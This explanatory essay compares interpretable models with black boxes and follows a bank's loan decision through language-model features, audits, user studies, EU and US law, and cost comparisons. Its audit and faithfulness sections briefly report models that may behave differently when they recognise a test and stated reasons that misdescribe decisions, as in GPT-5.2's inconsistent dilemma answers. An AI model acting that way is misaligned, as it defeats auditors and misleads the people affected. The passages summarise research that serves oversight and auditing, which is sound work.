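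| Task | Word counts | Ten features, first version | Ten features, revised | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 4 topics | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Comments, 7 emotions | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| FICO loans | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

On the loan data, the language model alone was no more accurate than chance. In one balanced test, it labelled 81% of applicants as risks. The logistic regression on the revised features classified 69% of applicants correctly, not far below the 72% for the small decision tree that Rudin's group fitted to the full dataset. The regression's largest weight was on card balances above 40% of the credit limits, close to the 37% threshold in FasterRisk's points table.

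The experiments used only 500 cases per task, with 100 in each test split, so a difference of three or four points could easily be chance. The loan data are also an odd test of the method because they already have named columns. A computer can check whether a balance is above 40% without a language model, and an ordinary tree algorithm would search for such thresholds anyway. News topics are a better test, and on them the readable model lost more than eight points.

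Readers can see all the weights in the final step, but the answers to the ten questions still come from a black box. If Claude wrongly decides that a text contains financial terms, the logistic regression uses the wrong answer. Readers can discover the error only by checking the text, which is at least possible when the question is concrete. Aug-GAM avoids this problem because it doesn't need a language model after training.

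A feature's name can also be misleading. Two of the ten loan features refer to "illegal" and "legal" trades. FICO's data describe overdue accounts, not crimes, so these are probably garbled column names. An applicant refused for "recent illegal-trade activity" would be worse off than one given no explanation.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) asks a language model what distinguishes pairs of items, then combines the answers statistically. The method found readable features linked to persuasion in online debates and predicted about as well as established methods. *ACT* (2025) builds a decision tree that splits on a language model's answers to questions, because trees that split on single words handle negation and irony poorly.

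### General tasks

Each of these models performs one narrow task. No interpretable model matches current language models at general tasks, such as answering open questions, writing and programming.

The most ambitious attempt so far is an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. The company says in its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that it can trace each word or word fragment the model generates to the prompt, to concepts people can understand and to the training data. The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), reports an average score of 51.6% on seven standard tests, with 46.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 8.0% on a set of mathematics problems. The average is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

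These are the developer's own figures, and the comparison leaves out the much larger leading models. The model is also interpretable only in a limited sense. A trace can show which concepts contributed to a word, but nobody could work through eight billion parameters by hand. The concepts may also leak, as they do in smaller models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys many other designs, so this may change.

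The gap doesn't carry over to every narrow task. A large language model can write an essay about credit risk, but it was useless at predicting that risk from FICO's data. A model made of ten weighted questions did much better.

### Querying a language model

People usually have to study leading language models from the outside. The simplest method is to remove part of the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the bank gives a language model Maria's file and asks whether to approve the loan. If removing the sentence about her late payments changes the answer from "refuse" to "approve", that sentence affected the answer.

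Deleting words can make a prompt nonsensical, so *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces them with a placeholder to preserve the grammar. But a file with visible gaps differs from one that never included late payments, and the model might treat the gap itself as a warning sign.

Shapley values can divide the credit for a model's output among the words of a prompt, as they do among the columns of a table, but the computation soon becomes unmanageable as the prompt gets longer. A 1,000-word prompt has about 10³⁰¹ subsets of words. Sampling random orders of the words reduces the number of queries, but even one order requires about 1,000 queries, with an average length of 500 words. A hundred orders require about 100,000 queries and 50 million words of input. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles both the number of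 queries and their average length, so the total input quadruples.

Scoring paragraphs instead of words takes far fewer queries. A file with ten paragraphs has only 1,024 combinations of paragraphs to keep or remove, few enough to try them all. The result shows which paragraph mattered but not which fact in it. If the model's answers vary from one run to the next, each combination needs several queries.

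Free text is harder to explain because Shapley values and LIME both need a number for each output. For a yes-or-no question, the number can be the share of runs in which the model approves the loan. If the model writes a letter to Maria instead, someone has to choose how to score the letter. One option is to measure how similar it is to the original letter. But "we have approved your loan" and "we have refused your loan" differ by one word, while two refusals in different styles may share hardly any words. A second language model could judge whether the decision is the same, but that model is another black box. Its score would also depend on whether it was asked to compare the decision or the tone, and could miss a change in the other.

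### Do a model's stated reasons predict its behaviour?

Unlike a random forest, a language model can generate an explanation of its decision when prompted. That explanation is also model output, and it may sound plausible without describing what determined the decision.

One way to check a language model's explanation of its decision is to ask it for a small edit to the input that would change the decision, then submit the edited version. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) evaluates such edits by whether the prediction changes, how small the edit is and how well it matches the evidence that people consider relevant. An edit can meet the first criterion and fail the last, since a model may decide for reasons that no person would accept.

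Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They turned rows from seven datasets into questions, for example whether a patient has heart disease. For each of 7,000 pairs of similar cases, a second language model saw the first model's answer to one case and had to predict its answer to the other. It did this once without the stated reasons and once with them. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons achieve:

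gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10/30, or 33%. The stated reasons helped for every model, with gains from 11% to 37%. The gain also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

The reasons are therefore informative on average, but most of the benefit doesn't come from a model's special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's reasons with those of a model from a different family that had given the same answer, and about nine-tenths of the gain remained in every family. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The small difference was consistent, so the models' own reasons seem to contain some extra information.

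Some reasons made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on which model gave the reasons, all five predicting models were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

In the income-prediction task, reasons were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation. Such contradictions weren't mainly about race or sex. Random variation explains part of the shortfall. For one model, even a perfect predictor could have gained only 78%, and the measured gain was 36%. The study also had language models rather than people read the reasons, and it used short answers rather than free text. Mayne and colleagues consider extending it to free text an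 open problem and warn that a good average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

Someone who can query a language model can test a single decision directly by changing the input, as with any other model, so the model's stated reasons are most useful for choosing which of the many possible changes to try.

### Is query access enough for an audit?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more than black-box access. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can show that a model never fails. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million. An auditor who tries 100,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous answer, but a service that receives ten million prompts a day would produce about ten of them daily.

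Auditors can do better by choosing their prompts than by using random ones, but then the results depend on which tests they think of, and a developer who knows the tests can fix those cases without fixing the cause. Auditors also can't use queries to separate a model from the filters around it. If a filter blocks every dangerous answer in the test, the auditor doesn't learn what the model would do without the filter.

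Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. The first is to the model's internals, which allows them to:

- **Search for failures more efficiently.** Auditors can calculate which change to an input would most affect the output. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on open models and reusing the results.
- **Look for information inside the model.** To check whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics, auditors can test whether its internal activity reveals those politics at all.
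- **Train the model further.** A small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training and reveal abilities that ordinary prompts don't.

The second kind of access is to information about how the developer built the model, including training data, documentation and internal test results. Audits of widely used training datasets have found hateful material and images of child abuse that earlier checks had missed. Auditors could protect trade secrets by running their tests on the developer's servers or working at its offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site.

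Examining a model's internals has limits too. If a test finds no trace of a user's politics, the information may be absent or the test may be too weak. Casper and colleagues admit that thorough analysis of large networks is still an unsolved problem. Even developers with full access can lack good tests. According to Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

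*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries give evidence about the actual system, work for any kind of model, are easy to repeat many times and carry less risk than stronger access. Query access can be necessary, as this paper argues, and still be insufficient, as Casper and colleagues argue. Google went further in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

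Another claim in the defence is that query results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is true of a points table, which gives the same result whoever submits the application, but less certain for a language model that can recognise a test. Mayne and colleagues reported in 2026 that they saw signs of this, but rarely. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, more queries of the same kind won't correct the error.

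In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found that the publicly known voluntary audits of leading models by outsiders had relied on queries and limited documentation. Independent research in 2026 can still depend on the same access. Mayne and colleagues compared the leading closed models through their outputs. To study how explanations change during training, they used Olmo 3, an open model with versions saved at different stages.

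## Which should be used when the decision matters?

Auditors have to examine whatever model a company uses, but the company can choose its model. Rudin argues that if a decision could seriously harm someone, the company should choose an interpretable model unless it can show that none is accurate enough.

### The case for a readable model

The argument for interpretable models is that an approximate explanation of a black box can mislead the people who rely on it, and that on tabular data an interpretable model is often about as accurate. If both claims are true, a black box often adds risk with little or no gain in accuracy, so anyone who wants to use one should have to prove that it is necessary.

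Rudin also gives practical reasons, one of which is that people often need to combine a model's output with information the model doesn't use. COMPAS does not count the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many of them don't know it is left out. If Maria has a guarantor for her loan, a loan officer can see that the points table doesn't include guarantors, and can take hers into account without counting it twice.

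Complicated models also tend to need more data entry. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a score with 130 factors will contain at least one error for about 73% of people, compared with 3% for a score with three factors. This is an argument for using fewer inputs rather than for interpretability, since a black box could also use only three.

Her last reason concerns incentives. A company profits from selling a risk score, while the person scored may spend extra months in prison if it is wrong. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed predictions from the company BreezoMeter that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities, while other models rated it as dangerous. The model was secret, so outsiders couldn't find out what had gone wrong. An interpretable model might have made the same mistake, but people would have had a better chance of diagnosing it.

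Rudin sees some use for explanations of black boxes. She describes a neural network for chest X-rays that used the word "portable", which appears on images from one type of machine. She thinks either an interpretable model or an explanation of the black box would have exposed the problem. She also accepts that some important decisions may require a black box, although she had not found one in her work on health, criminal justice, energy and finance.

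### Two proposals for policy

Rudin's stronger proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box anyway might count as false advertising. Developers could no longer charge for each prediction, so she suggests paying them a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She concedes that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work.

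A ban on black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well would be hard to enforce. Someone would have to decide what "equally well" means, and a one-point gap in accuracy on 2,000 test cases could easily be due to chance. If only the company has the data, outsiders also can't show that an equally good interpretable model exists.

Rudin's weaker proposal is that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the difference in accuracy justifies the black box, and the company would at least have to try interpretable methods. But a company that wants to sell its black box has little reason to try hard. She complains that researchers put more effort into tuning their own methods than the ones they compare them with. The rule would work better if an independent tester fitted the interpretable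 models.

### When a black box may be the better choice

The best reason to use a black box is that it makes fewer harmful mistakes. Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 have a disease. A readable model finds 1,700 of them and a black box finds 1,760, with the same number of false alarms. If the hospital used the readable model, it would miss 60 more patients, and it would be hard to justify that to them by saying the hospital preferred a model it could read.

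The think tank Brookings argues in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that such trade-offs are common, particularly with neural networks. Agarwal argues on theoretical grounds in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* that simple models can also be less fair. In his framework, for any simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. The result shows only that the better classifier exists. A bank with 8,000 loans might be unable to find it, and the improvement might be tiny.

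The choice also depends on the type of decision. A patient mainly wants the right diagnosis. Patients competing for one transplant may also want to check that the hospital applied the same rules to everyone, even if those rules are slightly less accurate.

Companies have reasons to keep their models secret. They may not invest in a model that competitors can copy, and people may game a model that they can read. Rudin replies that a score that people can game is badly designed, because people should have to become better borrowers to improve their credit scores. But borrowers can game their debt ratio, as Lipton pointed out, and a bank may not have a better feature to use instead. Her reply is even weaker for fraud detection, because if a bank revealed that it never checks payments below $500, thieves would keep their payments below that amount.

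A black box already in use also has an advantage because the bank knows how it has performed, and replacing it takes time and money. Even an equally accurate replacement would change some decisions. If the bank's forest and points table disagree on one applicant in ten, switching would change the decision for those applicants.

Finally, testing can matter more than understanding. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show they work, although nobody fully knows how. Testing is most useful when outcomes arrive quickly and conditions stay the same, as with a spam filter. It is less reliable when the test data have the same flaw as the model, as in the pneumonia case. Even there, a trial using the model for real decisions might have revealed the danger to asthma patients.

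### Do people decide better with a readable model?

Rudin's argument assumes that people will use what they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants from Mechanical Turk. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a linear regression. Each used a version with either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions nearly always gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed mainly in how the model was presented to them.

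The first experiment had 1,250 participants, of whom 252 estimated apartment prices without a model. The other 998 guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than its users on typical apartments.

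Another apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. More surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd apartment. They also thought that people who had just guessed the model's high price might stick close to it. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. This experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

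weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million, they have moved halfway toward the prediction, so its weight is 0.5. People gave about the same weight to predictions from the simple visible model and the complicated hidden one. Calling the black box a "human expert" made no clear difference to the weight either.

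In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse than those who didn't when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant among those who were warned. The bank could therefore publish its points table but show loan officers a warning about unusual applications first, or ask for their own judgement before revealing the score.

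The participants were members of the public paid between $1 and $2.50, not loan officers who use the same table every day. The experiments also don't measure what a developer can learn from a readable model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the apartment with three bathrooms after seeing how much weight the model gave to bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box.

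### Do explanations help people predict a model?

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. They collected 2,166 answers from 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. The models were neural networks, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and another that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000.

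The students predicted the networks' outputs, saw explanations and then predicted the outputs for the same cases again. In one version of the test, the explanations were for other cases. In the other, the students saw an explanation of the original case and had to predict the output after several words or features changed. The networks had got half of the cases wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by knowing the right answer.

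The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw each kind of explanation. Before they saw any, their accuracy averaged 70.7% on the income data and 62.7% on the reviews.

| Explanation | Income data | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Similar example (prototype) | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| Steps towards the opposite prediction | +5.3 | −1.9 |
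| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Only LIME's improvement on the income data was statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval was wide, from about 2 to 20 points. When the researchers grouped the answers by type of test, prototypes significantly improved predictions about altered cases, by 9.5 points. That makes two significant results in twenty comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The prototypes also came from a different network, designed to compare each case with stored examples, so their result isn't evidence that explaining an existing black box helps.

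Anchors had looked much better in the 2018 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, but those students could answer "I don't know", while Hase and Bansal required an answer every time. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the network rated a review as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered review had "teary" in place of that word, so the anchor no longer applied, and students had to answer without any help from it.

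Students also couldn't tell which explanations were useful. On the film reviews, an increase in an explanation's rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A bank that asks customers whether they like an explanation may therefore learn little about whether they understand the decision.

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared black boxes with interpretable models. The study used two kinds of each to predict which Portuguese students were at risk of failing and what houses in King County, Washington, were worth. Participants had to predict a model's output and name its most important feature.

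Participants did no better with the interpretable models. The best results on both tasks came from black boxes, some with SHAP explanations and some without, but the overall difference between the two kinds of model was not statistically significant. One problem was that people who saw a decision tree often chose the feature at the top, even if it wasn't the most important. A reader of Maria's rule list could make the same mistake, because the list starts with late payments whether or not they matter most in her case.

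Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without knowing how it works. That may be enough for someone who only has to anticipate its decisions, but the study's two tasks don't test whether a person can find an error or prove it to a bank. Maria can recalculate her 45 points from the published table, but correctly predicting that the forest will refuse her wouldn't help her challenge the refusal.

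The study also shows why the bank should measure accuracy at the cutoff it uses for decisions. The black boxes and interpretable models had similar overall accuracy, but the black boxes did better on the 25% of cases with the highest scores. A school that can tutor only a quarter of its students needs to compare the models' accuracy on those cases.

### What the law requires

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to explain refusals. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or say that she can request them. This duty can arise before the applicant fills in a form. In an example from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender that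 tells someone it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy has already refused an application.

Section 1002.9(b) of the regulation requires the bank to give Maria the principal reasons it turned her down. It isn't enough to tell her that she failed to reach the qualifying score. With the points table, the bank can write that she had two late payments and that her debts exceeded 40% of her income.

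The rule doesn't require a readable model, so the bank could use an outside explanation to find the reasons for the forest's refusal, but they still have to be the real reasons. If LIME puts her debts first and SHAP puts her late payments first, the bank can't send whichever it prefers. It should at least improve each factor in the application in turn, rerun the forest and check that the score falls.

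The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2018 Rudin pointed out that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The EU Court of Justice partly answered this question in February 2025, in case C-203/22, which arose when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

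The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a list of every calculation would not be. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

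A counterfactual explanation of the forest could satisfy the ruling, because the bank can check it by running the altered application through the forest. Publishing all 500 trees would probably not satisfy it. A surrogate is riskier than a counterfactual, since it may reproduce the forest's decisions using features that the forest never used.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to have an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system explain what role the system played in a decision about them and what the main elements of the decision were. High-risk systems include most credit scoring of individuals. A points table covers only part of this explanation, because it doesn't show whether a loan officer could have overruled the score. Counterfactuals and attributions can help describe the main elements, but the bank also has to describe its own procedure.

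Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, the first of them to 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, applicants may not be able to rely on it until then.

### How the bank could choose

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) recommends trying several algorithms on data with meaningful features. If the algorithms perform similarly after tuning, the analyst should use the simplest or most meaningful model, study it and use what it reveals to improve the next version. If the differences are large, a neural network may be worth using. Rudin and Carlson don't explain how to put a price on a difference in performance, but the bank can calculate one from its own figures.

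**1. The bank runs several standard learners.** It uses cross-validation on its 8,000 training loans and sets aside the other 2,000. Suppose a small decision tree gets 83.0% right, logistic regression 83.4%, the random forest 84.9% and boosted trees 85.1%.

The second step is to compare the models' scores. The best and worst differ by only 2.1 points. As a rule of thumb, when scores are this similar, a good readable model may exist, so the bank has reason to look for one.

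**3.** The bank fits two readable models, a points table and an additive model. It checks whether loan officers can use them and corrects any strange points or curves. It tests these models and the forest on the 2,000 held-back loans only after finishing those checks and corrections.

**4. Pricing the gap.** Suppose a default costs the bank $3,000 and refusing a good borrower costs $1,000 in lost profit. The bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 25%, because at 25% the expected costs of lending and refusing are equal (0.25 × $3,000 = 0.75 × $1,000). The bank uses the training loans to set each model's cut-off at this level of risk.

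| Model | Accuracy | Defaulters approved | Good borrowers refused | Cost per application | Extra cost a year, for 5,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 85.0% | 120 | 180 | $270 | – |
| Additive model | 84.8% | 122 | 182 | $274 | $20,000 |
| Points table | 84.0% | 132 | 188 | $292 | $110,000 |

The bank also has to count the cost of running the forest responsibly. Suppose outside tests, explanation software and extra time spent on disputes cost $50,000 a year more for the forest than for either readable model. The additive model is then $30,000 a year cheaper than the forest overall, while the points table is $60,000 a year more expensive.

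These figures are uncertain. Suppose the table and the forest disagree on 200 of the held-back loans, 70 of which ended in default. The 95% range for the table's extra cost is then about −$25,000 to $245,000 a year, so the table might be cheaper than the forest.

The bank's data also cover only people it lent to, so it doesn't know whether those it refused would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random sample of applicants just above the cut-off. The $1,000 figure leaves out the harm to a good borrower who is refused a loan. Counting that harm slightly increases the forest's advantage, because the forest refuses fewer good borrowers.

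On these figures, the bank should use the additive model, because its three curves fit on one page and the forest's four fewer errors in 2,000 could easily be chance. If applicants must be able to work out their own scores by hand, the bank might still prefer the points table and accept the likely extra cost. If the best readable model cost $500,000 a year more than the forest, the bank would have a good reason to keep the forest.

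### If the bank keeps the forest

A black box used for an important decision needs different explanations for different people. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* notes that counterfactuals can help the person affected by a decision but don't meet the needs of the model's developers. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, found that researchers had tested most explanation methods on benchmark data without a clear user or purpose in mind. They propose deciding first who needs the explanation and what it should help that person do.

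For the bank, the choices could look like this:

| Who is asking | What they want to know | What to give them | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | What would have got her the loan | Several counterfactuals that change only things she can change | Run each altered application through the forest |
| Maria | Why the bank refused her | Shapley values that compare her with approved applicants | Improve each factor named and see whether the score falls |
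| Loan officer | Whether the next applicant will get the same decision | An anchor | Test the rule on new applications that it covers |
| Risk manager | What the forest relies on overall | Permutation importance for groups of correlated features, with ALE plots | Repeat the analysis after retraining |
| Developer | Whether the forest has learned a misleading clue | LIME charts for a varied set of cases, including errors | Test the forest on loans from another year or region |
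| Regulator | Whether the forest disadvantages a group | Approval and error rates for each group, plus direct queries | Compare them with the outcomes of real loans |

Rudin objects that even a correct counterfactual may not be useful, because the bank doesn't know which change would be easiest for Maria. She might find it easier to pay off debts than to get a better-paid job, or the reverse, and she might change her mind once she has tried. It would help to offer her several options, or a website where she could test other changes herself. The bank would have to limit the number of queries to stop competitors from copying the forest.

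Whenever the bank retrains the forest, it should also refit the additive model and recalculate the monetary value of the difference in accuracy, because new data could change which model is worth using.
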